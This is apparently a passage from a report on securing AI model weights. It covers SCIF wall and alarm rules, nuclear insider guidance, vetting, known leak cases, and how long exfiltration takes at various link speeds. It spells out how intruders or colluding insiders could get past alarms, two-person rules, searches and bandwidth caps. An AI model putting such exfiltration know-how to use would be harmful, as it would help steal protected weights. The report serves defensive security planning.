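The specification describes three suggested walls. All have three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs, and run from the true floor to the true ceiling:

- **Wall A** contains sound insulation and has no extra protection against force.
- **Wall B** adds steel mesh, welded or screwed to the studs every six inches.
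- **Wall C** adds half-inch plywood, glued and screwed to the studs.

Existing brick or concrete can replace any of them if it is strong enough. A vault is much stronger, with at least eight inches of reinforced concrete or, where concrete is impractical, quarter-inch steel plate.

The choice depends on whether the room is for open storage or for closed storage, in which staff lock everything in government-approved containers when they leave. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), version 1.5, gives these response times for sites inside the United States, and the 2021 change history lists no change to the construction rules:

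| Storage | Suggested wall | Maximum alarm response time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | A | 15 minutes |
| Open, with security in depth | A | 15 minutes |
| Open, without security in depth | B or C | 5 minutes |

Security in depth therefore triples the permitted response time for open storage and removes the need for mesh or plywood. This looks odd under the timely detection principle. The overseas rules refer builders to Walls B and C when a room must resist forced entry for five minutes. If the first alarm comes as an attacker starts on such a wall, guards with a five-minute response have no margin. Wall A has no stated resistance time, and an attacker with a saw could probably get through plasterboard long before guards with a 15-minute response arrived.

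Allowing a weaker wall at a site with security in depth only works against a break-in if the outer layers detect the intruder well before they reach the wall. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can count as security in depth, and the rule does not mention sensors on the fence. The accrediting official must approve the weaker wall. An AI lab without such an official should require a measured detection probability at the outer layer before it accepts one.

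The rules seem meant mainly to stop someone from entering unnoticed. They allow only one primary door, with an approved combination lock and deadbolt. Emergency exits have no hardware on the outside, and their alarms stay on at all hours. Every pedestrian door must close by itself and be impossible to remove by pulling out the hinge pins. Steel roll-up doors, common at data center loading docks, need deadbolts on both sides and an alarm.

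Windows should be few and must not open. Those less than 18 feet above the ground need an alarm and the same resistance to force as the wall. Duct openings larger than 96 square inches need steel bars or a grille, unless one side is under six inches. Securing the ducts is a minor job in an office but a large one in a computer hall, where air ducts can be big enough to walk through.

Inside the room, motion sensors cover the areas an intruder could reasonably reach, and switches cover the doors. A failed sensor or an opened equipment cover also triggers the alarm. The system has 24 hours of backup power, encrypts its signals to the monitoring station and runs separately from the fire alarm. If the system fails, cleared staff must occupy the room or guards must watch the perimeter until it works again.

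The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also specifies how to test the alarms. A tester walks four steps at one step per second, pauses, and repeats this throughout the room from different directions. The alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. Door switches must trigger before the door has opened by more than its own thickness. Staff repeat the tests every six months. Technicians must investigate if an alarm system, or a separately controlled part of one, produces more than one false alarm in 30 days.

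These tests measure whether sensors detect a person walking normally, but an attacker may crawl, move slowly or shield the sensor. A pass therefore gives a lab a starting figure for the calculation, which it should lower for a skilled attacker.

### Why a running cluster counts as open storage

A training cluster cannot meet the conditions for closed storage, because the weights stay readable in the chips' memory throughout a run, which can last for months. Staff cannot lock the weights in a safe each evening, and a locked rack door is not an approved container. Encrypting the drives does not solve this, since a running machine needs the keys to read its own checkpoints.

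Other SCIF categories do not fit either. A "secure working area" has no storage, so staff must remove or destroy everything before they leave. A room in "continuous operation" can use Wall A because authorised people are always there, but the overseas rules still require enough approved containers or vault space for all the material. A few technicians spread across a large hall are also less likely to notice a stranger than people in a full office.

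Treating a cluster as open storage requires an alarm response within five minutes, or within 15 if the site has security in depth. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, a page of the SL5 draft, gives only the five-minute limit. But it also recommends layers of security around a Red Zone, so it is unclear whether the Task Force rejected the 15-minute limit or just abbreviated the rule. The five-minute limit is the better choice for a lab worried about insiders.

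Staff arm the motion sensors in a SCIF when the last person leaves, but in a data hall with technicians at all hours, the sensors may never be armed. The control unit must be able to keep some sensors armed while others are off, so a lab could arm each row of racks separately and disarm only the row where someone has a work order.

### Alarm stations and response forces

INFCIRC/225 recommends that sites with Category I or II nuclear material have a permanently staffed central alarm station, protected well enough to keep working during an attack. For Category I, another station or similar backup should be able to take over. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2011), a Sandia workbook on INFCIRC/225, distinguishes guards, who patrol, check alarms, escort people and control entry, from response forces, who are armed, equipped and trained to counter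 attempted theft or sabotage. Response forces can be based on or off the site.

Under the SCIF rules, the response force protects the room until someone cleared for its contents arrives, which can take up to 60 minutes. Staff must treat every alarm as an unauthorised entry until that person has inspected the room and looked for a cause. Labs should copy this practice, because a guard who finds a closed door and an empty corridor cannot tell whether someone has tampered with a server.

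A well-protected commercial data center has similar layers on paper. A visitor passes a fence and gate, a reception desk and often a vestibule with two interlocked doors that admits one person at a time. Cameras and badge readers cover the route to the server hall. The guards usually work for a contractor and call the police if an intruder resists, so the response time depends on police who have other calls to answer and may not know the building.

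Several of the layers may also work badly. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a report for the US security industry's trade body, describes cameras that are supposed to recognise faces but are mounted 18 feet up, and perimeter systems that do not work until after the data center has opened. Operators sometimes discover missing components only after the warranty expires. Many sites also open one hall while construction continues next door, so construction workers and live racks share a campus. Physical security typically gets 5 percent or less of the building budget, and designers often cut it late in a project.

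According to Dunton, operators want to replace fixed guard posts with automated detection and remote control rooms. Remote staff can check an alarm faster than a guard on foot and can lock doors to delay an intruder, but they cannot physically stop one. Operators told Dunton that AI video analysis cut nuisance alarms by up to 90 percent. The report does not describe how this figure was tested, and the trade body's members sell such systems. Even half that reduction would be valuable, as long as the software does not also discard real alarms.

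RAND's requirements are closer to the nuclear model, with armed guards present at all times at SL5. But guards at federal nuclear weapons sites have specific legal authority to use force. American law generally does not let private guards use deadly force merely to protect property, and model weights are property, even if they are dangerous. A lab that counts on an armed response when estimating its chance of neutralisation would need to know what its guards may lawfully do.

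### What tests and break-ins have found

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tested guards at power plants with mock attacks since the early 1990s. A small team tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core, while the guards defend the plant with simulated weapons. By 1998, the commission's teams had tested 57 plants and found significant weaknesses at 27 of them.

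The true rate may have been worse. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the exercises as infrequent and unrealistic. Plants knew the date in advance and sometimes added guards or barriers for the exercise, and the mock attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics. The commission revised the programme in 2004, training the attack team better and testing each plant at least once every three years. Attackers have since succeeded in a small minority of exercises. This suggests that regular testing helps, although the attackers stay within the design basis threat, whose details are not public. The exercises also simulate sabotage, so the attackers do not have to escape.

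A 2012 break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium, showed that a well-funded security system can fail. Early on 28 July, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at the concrete.

The Energy Department's inspector general found the following month that sensors had detected the activists. But false alarms were common, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and mistook it for maintenance work. The first officer on the scene let the activists move around and take things out of their bags.

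In the formula's terms, the sensors worked but the assessment failed, so the fences delayed the activists and nobody used the delay. The incident is evidence against any estimate that relies on the quality of the equipment, because a paper calculation for Y-12 would have assumed a working camera and a prompt, suspicious guard. It does not show that thieves could have removed uranium, since the activists did not enter the building or try to steal anything.

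The inspector general reported in 2004 that guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios before an exercise in June 2003, which made the results unreliable. A lab whose own security department plans, runs and scores its tests could easily get unreliable results too.

GAO's tests of federal office buildings more closely resemble conditions at a commercial data center, because contractors supply the guards. In 2009, its investigators carried bomb components through the checkpoints of all 10 high-security buildings they tested in four cities, then assembled the devices in places such as restrooms and walked around with them. The investigators had kept the liquid explosive too weak to detonate. In tests GAO reported in 2024, investigators tried 27 times to bring items such as a baton or pepper spray into 14 buildings. Guards missed the items in about half of the attempts.

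Neither set of buildings was a random sample, so the figures do not give a national failure rate, but they still count against any plan that relies on a lobby search. A memory card that can hold a compressed model is far smaller than a baton, and a guard who searches hundreds of honest employees has little reason to expect to find such a card.

For a lab, the reactor exercises provide evidence about armed defence, and the office tests provide evidence about routine searches. Y-12 is a single case but probably the most instructive, because its failures came from ordinary neglect that could occur at any site that has gone years without an incident. The practical response is to test without warning, include the people who watch the screens in those tests, and repair broken equipment before relying on it.

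### When the thief only needs a copy

For theft, the nuclear method counts the time a thief needs to get out as well as in, because guards can still succeed by catching the thief at the fence with the plutonium. A thief stealing data, however, can send it out before leaving. Suppose the thief in the improved data center above wants the encryption keys, and 50 of the last 60 seconds are the run back to the fence. The keys are small enough to send by phone in a moment, and arresting the thief afterwards does not recover them. The run back therefore no longer counts as delay. The remaining delays fall to 250, 160 and 10 seconds, the door alarm again comes too late, and the probability of interruption drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

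Copying a trillion-weight model, compressed to half a terabyte, takes more than eight minutes at one gigabyte per second. If the thief has no faster way to take the model, that delay gives the guards a better chance of stopping the theft than any of the walls does. Pulling out the drives takes only seconds, so the delay helps only if the drives are encrypted and the thief can't reach the keys.

A facility can also protect the weights within seconds of an alarm, long before guards arrive. Cutting the power soon clears the chips' memory, and erasing the local encryption keys makes the drives unreadable. But a false alarm would interrupt an expensive training run, and a saboteur could trigger the system on purpose. A lab could reduce these risks by requiring two different sensors to detect an intrusion before the system acts, and by keeping backup keys at another site.

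The calculation works less well for an intruder who does not intend to take anything during the break-in. Someone who attaches a small device to a cable may need a minute at the rack, and the theft could follow over several weeks. The calculation counts the intruder as successful once the device is in place, but the lab can still prevent much of the loss by finding it in time. After an unexplained alarm, staff should therefore search the machines for new hardware before trusting them again, even if nothing is missing.

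Employees are harder to include. A technician with a valid badge and a work order sets off no alarm, so the probability of detection can be close to zero at every point on the route. Extra delay then has no effect. Matter analyses insiders separately, using worksheets that record each kind of employee's knowledge, access and authority.

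## People with authorised access

Every site needs people with authorised access, so its operators have to choose them carefully and still assume that some of those choices were wrong.

### Insiders in nuclear guidance

The IAEA defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to a nuclear site, its material or its sensitive information who could steal, commit sabotage or help someone else do so. This includes contractors and people who have only remote access to a computer system.

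A passive insider only supplies information, such as the guards' shift times. At an AI lab, this could be an employee who tells a foreign intelligence service which racks hold the checkpoints. An active insider opens a door, disables a sensor or carries something out, and may be willing to use violence. A technician who attaches a device to one of the lab's network cables would be an active insider. Both kinds can act alone, with outsiders or with colleagues, and some cooperate only because of threats.

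The IAEA divides countermeasures into preventive and protective ones. Preventive measures reduce the number of hostile people with access and the harm each of them could do. They start with identity and background checks before hiring, but someone who was trustworthy when hired may later fall into debt or develop a grievance. The US Department of Energy therefore runs a continuing reliability programme for staff in its most sensitive nuclear jobs. These staff have a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment and a security review each year, and can be tested at random for drugs and alcohol.

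Separation of duties is also preventive, because it divides a sensitive task so that nobody controls all of it. In a data center, the person who manages the encryption keys should not be able to remove the drives.

Protective measures, which include cameras, exit searches, inventories, escorts and the two-person rule, deal with an insider who has already started a malicious act. INFCIRC/225 recommends escorts in the protected area for anyone whose trustworthiness the operator has not established, including temporary repair workers. It also recommends constant surveillance of inner areas, which hold Category I nuclear material, whenever anyone is inside, for example through the two-person rule.

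### Clearances and who may enter a SCIF

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, sets out the steps of the clearance process the US government uses to decide whom to trust with classified information. A government agency or a contractor with clearance must sponsor the applicant, who then fills in a long questionnaire. The agency runs initial checks on identity, citizenship, credit and criminal records, and may grant an interim clearance while the rest of the process continues. An investigator verifies the answers and, for sensitive posts, interviews the applicant and people who know them. A trained official then decides the case under government-wide guidelines. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological exam.

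Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five to ten years. The government now enrols them in continuous vetting, which automatically checks databases for warning signs such as arrests, unusual foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. Holders must also update their security questionnaire every five years and report worrying behaviour by themselves or their colleagues.

A person with a clearance may access specific information only if they need it for their work, and a Department of Energy security briefing states that rank or office gives nobody a right to it. To enter a SCIF unescorted, a person needs approval for compartmented intelligence and a place on the room's access list. Staff put sensitive material out of sight before anyone else enters, and escort them throughout the visit. An authorised person can usually work alone inside, because the SCIF rules do not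 impose a general two-person rule.

STIG Viewer (2026), a site that publishes US defence security rules, reproduces a requirement for classified storage rooms in general. It allows automatic entry control during working hours, using a card reader combined with a PIN or a biometric check, but a cleared person must be in the room or watching it from just outside. A data hall that runs for hours with nobody in it, behind badge readers alone, would not meet this requirement.

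### Who works in a commercial data center

On an ordinary day, a large commercial data center admits its own technicians, engineers who maintain power and cooling, cleaners and contract guards. Equipment makers send engineers to replace failed parts. In a colocation center, other tenants' staff also enter, and the building's owner usually offers "remote hands", a service in which its employees work on a customer's machines on request.

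AI clusters need many maintenance visits because they contain so many parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 percent of them to hardware. That is about six hardware failures a day, and at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 37. Restarting a machine fixes some of these failures and repairs can wait for a batch, but technicians still need access to the hall during a training run that lasts months.

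Background checks for this workforce typically confirm identity, the right to work and past jobs, and search several years of criminal records. Some employers add a credit check or a drug test. These checks can reveal a convicted thief or a false CV, but they are unlikely to reveal that an applicant has a relative whom a foreign government could threaten. Many employers run the checks only once, at hiring. A lab that rents space does not hire most of these people, so it has to write its requirements into contracts with the landlord, the guarding company and the equipment makers.

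Escorts provide less protection than they appear to if they don't understand the work. A guard can see that a visiting engineer is replacing a network card, but probably can't tell whether the new card has been altered. The escort for anyone touching the machines should be a technician who has read the work order and can check the part's serial number against it.

### Sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft

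Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute for clearances, in which the lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to covered models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for "custodians" of the weights. A separate document defines the levels in between.

| Level | Added checks and monitoring | Added obligations |
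|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Notify the lab of travel, accept dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving |

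The disclosure form is modelled on the government's SF-86 questionnaire, but the lab can check the answers only against sources that private companies may lawfully use. People with access are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1, falling to every 13 months at SenL-5.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a continuous escort from a SenL-5 holder, who logs the visitor's actions. A visit by a vendor's engineer therefore seems to occupy two people from the most heavily vetted group in the company. The entry vestibules have multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping in.

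This rule suits data halls better than offices. Offices on the protected network are also Red Zones, so researchers who never handle the weights directly would need custodian-level vetting to walk to their desks alone. If most researchers then hold SenL-5, the level no longer distinguishes the few people who can move a model. The draft may be moving towards a narrower rule, since the online edition of *Personnel Screening* (SL5 Task Force, 2026), last updated in June, refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. Requiring the strictest vetting for Weight Enclaves and a lower level for the surrounding offices would follow the graded approach more closely.

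Completed vetting forms are also a security risk. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, hackers took background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. If a lab records its employees' debts and foreign relatives in one database, a foreign intelligence service would find that database very useful for recruitment. The forms need nearly as much protection as the research.

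### What a second person can prevent

Under the IAEA's definition of the two-person rule, both people must be authorised and know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. Commercial versions tend to focus on entry. The Secure Controls Framework, a widely used control catalogue, includes *Dual Authorization for Physical Access*, which requires two people with separate cards, keys or PINs to open a high-security cage. This keeps a lone thief out but does not require the second person to stay or watch.

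Controls on physical access also have to match controls on network access, because having two technicians watch each other at the rack does not stop a single administrator from copying the weights remotely. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two people to authorise critical operations on covered models, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. They suggest enforcing this by splitting cryptographic secrets so that neither person can proceed alone.

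Two colluding insiders can defeat the two-person rule when they are paired, and rotating partners only delays this. Suppose a site randomly pairs its 200 technicians for each shift, and a foreign state has recruited two of them. The chance that those two are paired on a given shift is 1 in 199. Over 250 shifts, about a year's work, the chance that they are paired at least once is 1 − (198/199)²⁵⁰, or about 72 percent.

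A better arrangement pairs people from different groups, such as a technician and a trained security officer who report to different managers. Two corrupt technicians would then never be alone together, and a hostile state would have to recruit from both groups. RAND's SL4 measures call for a third person's approval, and an SL5 site should require at least that, for instance by having a remote control room approve each opening of a rack.

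### Can private vetting be enough?

The SL5 Task Force has not settled whether a company can vet its own staff well enough to stop a leading state. It is developing two options. One is a formal partnership with the government, which would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. The other is the set of sensitivity levels, which a lab can introduce on its own.

The main weakness of private vetting is that companies have limited information. They can check court, employment and credit records, but they cannot look up whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. Anthropic also warned in the filing that states could pressure employees after they join, which no check at hiring can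 detect.

Weak information also produces many false suspicions. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees works for a foreign state, and a check flags 80 percent of agents but also 5 percent of honest staff. The check would flag about 51 people, at most one of them an agent. The company would have to investigate them all without the government files that might clear most of them, and the check would still have a one in five chance of missing the agent.

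State law adds further limits. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an applicant must disclose its nature and scope, get the applicant's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they would not want to share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. The testimony came from Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. A lab that uses its own investigators may avoid part of this problem, but a second California law gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds, including data from monitoring.

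The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also lists Illinois's biometric privacy law as a possible obstacle. That law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it lets people sue over violations. A site with biometric readers at its doors can comply mostly through careful paperwork. A federal law probably matters more, because it bars most private employers from requiring polygraph tests, which some intelligence agencies use.

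Government clearances would remove several of these limits, but a Top Secret case has recently taken around eight months, and access to compartmented intelligence is generally open only to citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This overstates how many would be excluded, since it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but the loss would still be large. Researchers who could not get a clearance might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad, possibly in China, which actively recruits them. American law also generally forbids private labs from employing only citizens unless another law or a government contract requires it.

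Access rules based on nationality can be disruptive. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also barred its own foreign employees from using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

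Just Security recommends grading checks on staff by their level of access. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a check against government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities would answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who can move raw weights would face something close to a government clearance review. Contacts and conduct are better evidence of risk than nationality, although a trained agent will try to hide them.

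The screening used at American nuclear power plants may be a workable compromise. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the plant's owner, a private company, decides who may enter unescorted after a background investigation and a psychological assessment. The law also gives the company the results of an FBI fingerprint check, and supervisors must watch for changes in behaviour. Most workers do not need a security clearance. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for exempting AI labs from parts of employment law, and wants federal agencies to develop the labs' screening.

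The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships could include help with vetting. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but an employee might lose their job over an accusation they could not see or answer, so the system would need an independent appeals process.

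The reactor model seems suitable for technicians, guards and most researchers, and a full government review for the few custodians. Private vetting alone could plausibly be enough for SL3, where the concern is disgruntled employees and criminals. It probably could not support a claim to SL5, because governments have far better information and still clear people who go on to betray them.

### What known cases suggest

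Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied over two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described the chips and software of the data centers where Google trains its models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded it to a personal computer, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). By then he had founded an AI company in China.

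A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stand, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing in October, when the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities that it linked to the case.

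Walls, guards and a two-person rule in the server hall would not have stopped Ding, because he took files that were accessible from an office computer. A Red Zone would have stopped him if it had kept those files on a network with no route to a personal account. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A vestibule with a biometric check would have exposed his absence, but only months after he had finished copying the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so the case is better evidence about ordinary insiders than about what a state's intelligence service could do.

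In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on charges of hiding an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) also describes a court filing alleging that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal had been trying to recruit him for a new AI company. No court has yet tested the charges.

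Securing the data center would not have protected against a recorder in an office. Regular searches for hidden devices could have found it, and tighter limits on who may enter the room could have kept it out. A camera recorded someone behind the television where the device was. Such footage helps an investigation but does not stop anyone from listening in the meantime. According to Constantin, OpenAI now has separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, with different access rules. Meta goes further and keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

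A clearance and a SCIF can both fail to prevent leaks. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, was cleared for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. From 2022 he shared hundreds of pages of it with an online chat group, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force's inspector general found that night-shift staff sometimes spent hours alone in the facility and that nobody monitored what they printed. Supervisors had seen Teixeira taking notes on intelligence he did not need and had told him to stop, but the unit did not report the full facts to security officials. A second person on the night shift would have made printing and removing documents much riskier, and searches at the exit might have found the paper. Stronger walls or faster guards would not have helped. Data centres also have small night crews, who often work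 alone in different parts of the building.

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the plant in 1992, enough to fall into the IAEA's Category II. The plant's accounts allowed for a loss of about 3 percent during processing. Smirnov lost less than that and took home the difference, a few dozen grams at a time over several months. The accounts balanced throughout, and the police caught him by chance while looking for other thieves.

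Smirnov left through the gate like everyone else, so a fence could not have stopped him. A radiation detector at the exit could have caught him, and a second person at the scales would have made it harder to hide the surplus. A lab that limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave could repeat the plant's mistake if it checks only each day's total, because an insider who stays just below the limit can eventually remove a whole model.

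## Stopping copies from leaving the building

A lab has to restrict every way that copies of model weights could leave the building, because copying leaves the originals in place and an inventory check would find nothing missing. Stealing uranium reduces a plant's stock, so better scales could have exposed Leonid Smirnov when he was taking it home from the Luch plant.

### Counting plutonium and counting copies

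Nuclear material accounting is a form of stocktaking. The operator divides a plant into areas, measures what each one holds at the start of a period and compares the records with a new measurement at the end:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The operator investigates when the result is larger than these causes can explain. This method works poorly for large flows. A plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of about 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Sealed fuel assemblies are much easier to account for, since inspectors can count them and check the seals.

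Counting items also works in a data center, where every drive has a serial number and a place in a rack. Regular counts would reveal a missing drive within days, but not whether someone had copied one.

A register of checkpoints helps limit the number of copies that need protection. It should record where each copy is, who approved it and when staff destroyed it. Some labs may have trouble compiling one. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to decline. Walls and network limits at the data center don't protect a copy on a laptop, so finding those copies should come first.

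Hardware security modules let a lab detect the theft of an encryption key by taking inventory, as a nuclear facility does with plutonium. Each module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally and never reveals it, so a thief who wants the key has to take the module. An intruder who controls an authorised machine can still use the module to decrypt files, so the lab also needs to log each use of the key.

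*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the nearest thing to a material balance for data. Optical splitters would tap every wire between a cluster and the outside world, and a device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. An auditor could later pick any stretch of traffic and demand the original data. A separate gateway would remove signals that hashes cannot capture, such as messages hidden in the timing of packets. A demonstration device is expected to cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

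Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for international AI agreements, where the data center's owner is the suspect. A lab worried about thieves would get a reliable record of what data left, but perhaps only after the model had been stolen, and the record would not cover a drive carried out by hand.

### Phones, searches and drives

People entering a SCIF typically hand over their phones and belongings, and inspectors regularly look for devices left inside, as *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes. Thiergart and colleagues also ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones, and require technicians to remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment that stays. Hearing aids and insulin pumps need case-by-case decisions because many now contain radios.

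A phone or memory card connected to a machine is a greater threat to the weights than a phone's camera. If each photograph of a screen captured 100 kilobytes, a thief would need five million photographs to take a half-terabyte model. A 256-bit encryption key, however, is only 64 hexadecimal characters, which someone could copy onto paper.

Exit searches are less effective for data than for nuclear material, because a memory card emits no radiation and is so light that a metal detector may well miss it. Finding one reliably would take an intrusive search of every person on every shift. It is probably better to seal ports and block unknown devices so that nothing in the hall can write to a card. Searches are more useful for catching stolen server drives, which are larger and often have metal cases.

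Drives also leave the building as warranty returns. A cluster with 10,000 drives and an annual failure rate of 1 percent has about two failures a week, and a manufacturer may want the failed drive back before honouring the warranty. A failed drive can still hold readable data, so the lab should buy the right to keep it.

Morgan Stanley's wealth management business hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, and did not check that the company had done the work. Some of the devices ended up on an internet auction site with unencrypted customer data still on them, and in 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the business $35 million. A lab can avoid this by encrypting every drive from its first day and having two people log and witness its destruction on site. Flash memory needs finer shredding than most office equipment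 provides, and the US National Security Agency asks for particles of two millimetres or less.

The SL5 draft requires large transfers between Weight Enclaves to go by encrypted drive. A courier who delivers a twelve-terabyte checkpoint in six hours moves data at an average of 4.4 gigabits a second, while a link capped at one megabit a second would need three years to send the same checkpoint. A lab with a strict network cap and casual rules for shipping drives would therefore leave by far the fastest route out of the enclave poorly protected. The receiving site should confirm the drive's serial number and seal before anyone sends the site the decryption key.

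### Cables between buildings

An attacker could tap the cables that run between buildings on a campus. CNSSI 7003, a 2015 instruction from the US Committee on National Security Systems, covers "protected distribution systems" for such cables. These systems typically run the cable through hardened conduit with sealed joints, and inspectors walk the route to look for damage. An alarmed carrier also has sensors that react when someone disturbs it.

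Ordinary SCIF rules require this protection only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require it for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when it is encrypted. The stricter rule seems justified against a state attacker, which could record the traffic and wait for a flaw in the encryption, or tamper with the equipment at either end.

Conduit is practical across a campus but not across a country, so for connections between facilities the draft relies on at least two encryption devices in series. The devices come from different suppliers so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each device should block all traffic if it fails, which means a failure in either one cuts the link. The Task Force has not yet worked out how to add backups without weakening the protection.

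Weight Enclaves in different facilities may not have any direct network connection to each other. The long-distance links serve the wider protected network, such as when a research office sends requests to a model in a distant data center.

### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A software fault or stolen password cannot make data flow backwards, because the receiving end has no transmitter.

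Most internet traffic depends on replies that confirm delivery. A diode blocks those replies, so it needs different software. The sender adds redundant data or sends the same data more than once, and the receiver repairs what it can without requesting retransmission. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) covers diodes made from ordinary equipment and cites lidi, a free program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI.

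What a data diode protects against depends on which way it points. Power plants often point one outwards, so that engineers can read instruments remotely and nobody can send commands in. This protects against sabotage but doesn't keep information secret. To keep weights secret, the diode should point inwards, so that code and data can enter but nothing can leave.

A model is of little use if its answers cannot leave the facility, so a service also needs an outward path. A fast outward diode could carry the weights out as easily as the answers. Using separate inward and outward diodes makes each path simpler to inspect, but an attacker who gets malicious code in through one can still send data out through the other. The outward path therefore needs a limit on how much data it can carry.

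### How long a model takes to leave

The minimum time for a theft over a network is the size of the file divided by the speed of the link:

Time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

One trillion weights at eight bits each take up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them out of the building takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second, or about 93 days at one megabit a second.

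| What the thief takes | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint (12 TB) | 2.7 hours | 11 days | 3 years | 304 years |
| Weights at 8 bits (1 TB) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days | 25 years |
| Weights at 4 bits (0.5 TB) | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days | 13 years |
| Half the weights at 4 bits (0.25 TB) | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |

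Compression halves the time, and a thief who copies only half the model and retrains the rest can halve it again. Nobody outside the labs knows how well that retraining would work on a frontier model, so the last row is a cautious assumption. Smaller models also take less time to copy out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates that a model with 70 billion weights at eight bits would take over three years at five kilobits a second. The trillion-weight model would take about 50 years at the same rate.

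Whether 93 days is long enough depends on how quickly the lab would notice the theft. According to IAPS, Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. A cap of one megabit a second might delay such a group without stopping it.

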